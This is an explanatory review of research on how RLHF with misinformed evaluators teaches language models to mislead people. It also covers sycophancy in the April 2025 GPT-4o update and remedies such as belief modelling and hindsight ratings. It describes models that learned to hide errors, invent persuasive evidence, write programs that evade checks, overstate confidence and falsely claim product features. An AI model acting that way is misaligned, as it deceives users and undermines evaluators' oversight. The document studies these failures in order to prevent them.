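RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors. Hiding them is rewarded as long as the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 60%. If the user knew that this assistant always hid errors, they would read every silent log as a failure, and hiding errors would no longer be rewarded. Lang and colleagues point out that apparent and true average value are equal if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this unrealistic.

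A trained policy shows deceptive inflation when it looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does and also leads the evaluator to overestimate its results by more. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

The other failure, overjustification, means giving up true value so that the evaluator underestimates the results less. Suppose the assistant now installs a package whose log is silent after a success, unless the assistant turns on a detailed log that lowers the value of a success from 6 to 5. The other values stay the same. If a suspicious user thinks that only 10% of silent logs mean success, the detailed log looks best. Its apparent and true averages are both 1.0, although the default log has a true average of 1.5. A trusting user who puts the figure at 90% overestimates the results instead. Skipping the installation then has an apparent value of 5.4, so the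 assistant learns to do nothing.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and would not have selected the truly best one, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. The result also applies to DPO, which fits the same apparent values.

### Errors that point the same way

Losses that correct for random label flips make this problem worse. If the user assigns a 10% probability to hidden failures, they prefer a hidden failure to a visible one about 92% of the time. Someone who knew what had happened would prefer it only 12% of the time. If a developer assumes that 5% of labels are random flips, rDPO adjusts the 92% to 97%, which is further from 12%. Assuming a flip rate above one half would reverse these labels, but also the correct ones elsewhere in the data.

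Estimating each annotator's reliability has the same weakness. Annotators who draw the same wrong conclusion from a log that shows no errors agree with one another, so they appear more reliable than the one person who checks the computer and finds the failed installation. Majority votes and larger samples also reinforce the mistake. Correcting it requires information about what the evaluators believed or what really happened.

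### Working back from beliefs

A developer who knows what evaluators believed can sometimes infer the true values from their labels. Suppose users who see a silent log are 20% sure of success after a quick run and 80% sure after a slow one, and the only other possibility is that no attempt was made. Their choices show that they score the silent log 3.6 higher after a slow run than after a quick one. Since their beliefs differ by 0.6, a success must be worth 3.6 / 0.6 = 6 more than no attempt. If users were equally sure in both cases, the two scores would be equal whatever a success was worth, so the developer could not infer its value from the labels.

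In general, two value functions fit the labels equally well if, for every observation, their averages under the evaluator's beliefs differ by the same constant. Lang and colleagues rule out some of these alternatives by also assuming that the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps. The labels then determine the true values in their version of the package example, but not in the graphics example. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hid errors, so the labels determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives a very high score to success with hidden errors fits just as well, and could again teach the assistant to hide them.

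Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. RLHF with the correct belief model found the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the labels did not determine the true values.

Developers will rarely know users' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated values, if knowing the beliefs exactly would be enough to determine the values. How small the errors in beliefs must be depends on the case. If users' beliefs after quick and slow runs differed by 0.02 and the developer assumed a difference of 0.04, the estimated value of a success would be half the real one.

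*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes evaluators' beliefs in terms of features, since nobody assigns probabilities to every state of a computer. The paper cites an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could attribute the positive feedback to grasping, which the evaluators meant to reward. Developers can recover the intended reward when evaluators' beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features that can occur.

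The developer doesn't know the evaluators' features either. Lang and Forré therefore propose using a broader model that can represent every pattern of values and feedback the true model allows, and they suggest building it from an existing large model. The broader model must still leave no ambiguity of its own, and no large experiment has tested the proposal yet.

Evaluators also have beliefs about what the system will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a skilled driver but could be fatal for a poor one, so the right label depends on how well the trained system will drive. In the paper's human study, telling participants different things about the system's abilities significantly changed their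 preferences. A model of evaluators' beliefs that fits one set of instructions may therefore not fit another.

### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for human evaluators to spot. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

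The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked programs. RLHF hardly changed correctness in any of the three settings, but people approved of more outputs afterwards. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

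| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so reduced effort does not explain the change. After RLHF, the arguments became more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, while the programs became harder to read and avoided the mistakes that students usually looked for. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

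*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the question-answering setup. Training used passages cut to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model can't check its answers, so training can reward almost no improvement except more persuasive wording.

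They repeated the experiment for the general reward model with full passages, the newer Llama 3.1 and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the text made a large difference. Both the policy and the reward model received the full passages, so the experiment does not separate the effect of giving them to the policy from that of giving them to the reward model.

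In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen's team argues that withholding the passage imitates evaluators who have no time to check a long text. Withholding it from evaluators is a fair way to test what happens when they lack information, but this does not justify withholding it from the policy too. The original figures are therefore good evidence that uninformed rewards can make wrong answers more convincing, but a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary RLHF does so.

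Chandna and colleagues' critique also has gaps. They found that training had cut off about a third of the prompts for the programming model, but they did not retrain that model or repeat the human study. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the learned reward rises. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, which can happen without reward hacking in this sense.

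### Confident wording

Tone is much easier to judge than accuracy, so evaluators who cannot check the facts may reward an assured tone. This can make the model overstate its certainty about facts, which is a separate problem from overconfidence about preferences. If 80% of people prefer a confidently worded wrong answer and the reward model predicts exactly 80%, its prediction is perfectly calibrated, but training on its rewards still teaches the policy to sound sure when it is wrong.

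Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took responses from the pairs in RewardBench and compared two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a random score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the response was the better or the worse of its original pair. A model trained with DPO had the same bias when used to score responses.

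Newer reward models still penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, by adding words such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. However, more emphasis does not always raise the score. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones, and hedged statements below zero.

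It is less clear how much this bias changes the trained model. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration (the match between stated confidence and accuracy), but their results for Llama 3 8B show a smaller calibration error after RLHF in 9 of 12 tests. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while the model's average stated confidence stayed at about 99%.

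Leng and colleagues found better evidence in a variant of the experiment, where they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts so that the biased reward model scored the stated confidence directly. Calibration error was larger after RLHF than before it in 9 of the 12 tests. The bias seems to harm calibration most when the responses rewarded in training include statements of confidence.

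Their remedies calibrate the reward. PPO-M continues training the reward model on the same responses with different confidence scores, so that it favours high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement s, scaled from 0 to 1, scores the remaining text as r, and changes the reward to

r + 2 · (r − recent average score) · (s − 0.5)

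If the recent average score is 1, a response that scores 2 earns a reward of 2.8 when its stated confidence is 90% and 1.2 when it is 10%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B's calibration error was 0.17 with ordinary RLHF, 0.12 with PPO-M and 0.05 with PPO-C, while accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%.

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C uses the correct answers in training. PPO-M treats a chosen response as deserving confidence, though it may only have been the better of two wrong answers, and PPO-C does the same for a response with a high score. If evaluators accept a persuasive falsehood, both methods will reward stating it with confidence.

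Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal representation, removing the direction that separates hedged from direct versions of the same answers before the model computes a score. The edited models scored direct versions higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged versions higher where they did not. General accuracy stayed about the same, but a similar edit did not fix sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. A better reward model also doesn't guarantee honest wording. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that language models' expressions of doubt still do not reliably match their internal confidence.

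### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed, among other things, how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that, together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it had "likely" amplified the shift.

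OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes the ratings while keeping the other changes. The ratings may have been the main cause, or the update may have been sycophantic only because the changes were combined. It is also unclear how much users lacked information. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to encouragement for a bad business plan may not know the plan is bad, or may simply enjoy praise.

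The checks before release had partly relied on the same kind of signal. In a small user trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results were good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model. The users' approval was not independent evidence about the model, because the model might have learned to win that approval.

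### Asking again after the outcome

OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested a version of this idea in a simulated shop, where an assistant can see the features of three products, while the customer sees at most their prices and has to rely on the assistant. Ordinary RLHF collects a rating at the end of the conversation. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) first simulates the customer's purchase and reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement before asking for the rating. A false claim can still influence the purchase, but not what the simulation reveals about the product.

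A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer during training. Afterwards, 200 people used the trained assistants and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The true value of the decision ranged from −1, for a product that failed the requirement, to 1, for the cheapest one that met it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
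| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants nearly equally before the outcome, which shows that they could not tell them apart by talking to them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had the features customers wanted. The share of answers making this claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information about it. Liang and colleagues concluded from the assistant's answers to multiple-choice questions that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

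The shop is an unusually easy setting for hindsight because a single fact determines whether a purchase was good, and the simulation has the correct product list. The results of medical or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so this kind of hindsight would not detect an assistant that wrongly talked customers out of good products.

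### Tools and AI assistance

Evaluators can sometimes avoid the wait by checking the facts themselves. In the graphics example, a command that reports whether the software works would remove most of the incentive to hide errors. But a tool helps only if it checks what the response got wrong. The students in Wen and colleagues' study still accepted many wrong programs, often because the programs passed every test the students had written. Since thorough checks take a lot of work, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few evaluations based on full information with many easier ones based on partial information.

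AI systems can help evaluators by breaking a task into smaller parts, writing tests, criticising a response or debating both sides of a question. Wen and colleagues observe that most studies of these methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter most here. An AI critic trained on people's approval may have learned to sound convincing even when it is wrong.

Evaluators could also get the missing information from the trained model. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question it about what happened, but nobody has a general way to ensure that the answers are honest. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the internal activity of their RLHF model, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.
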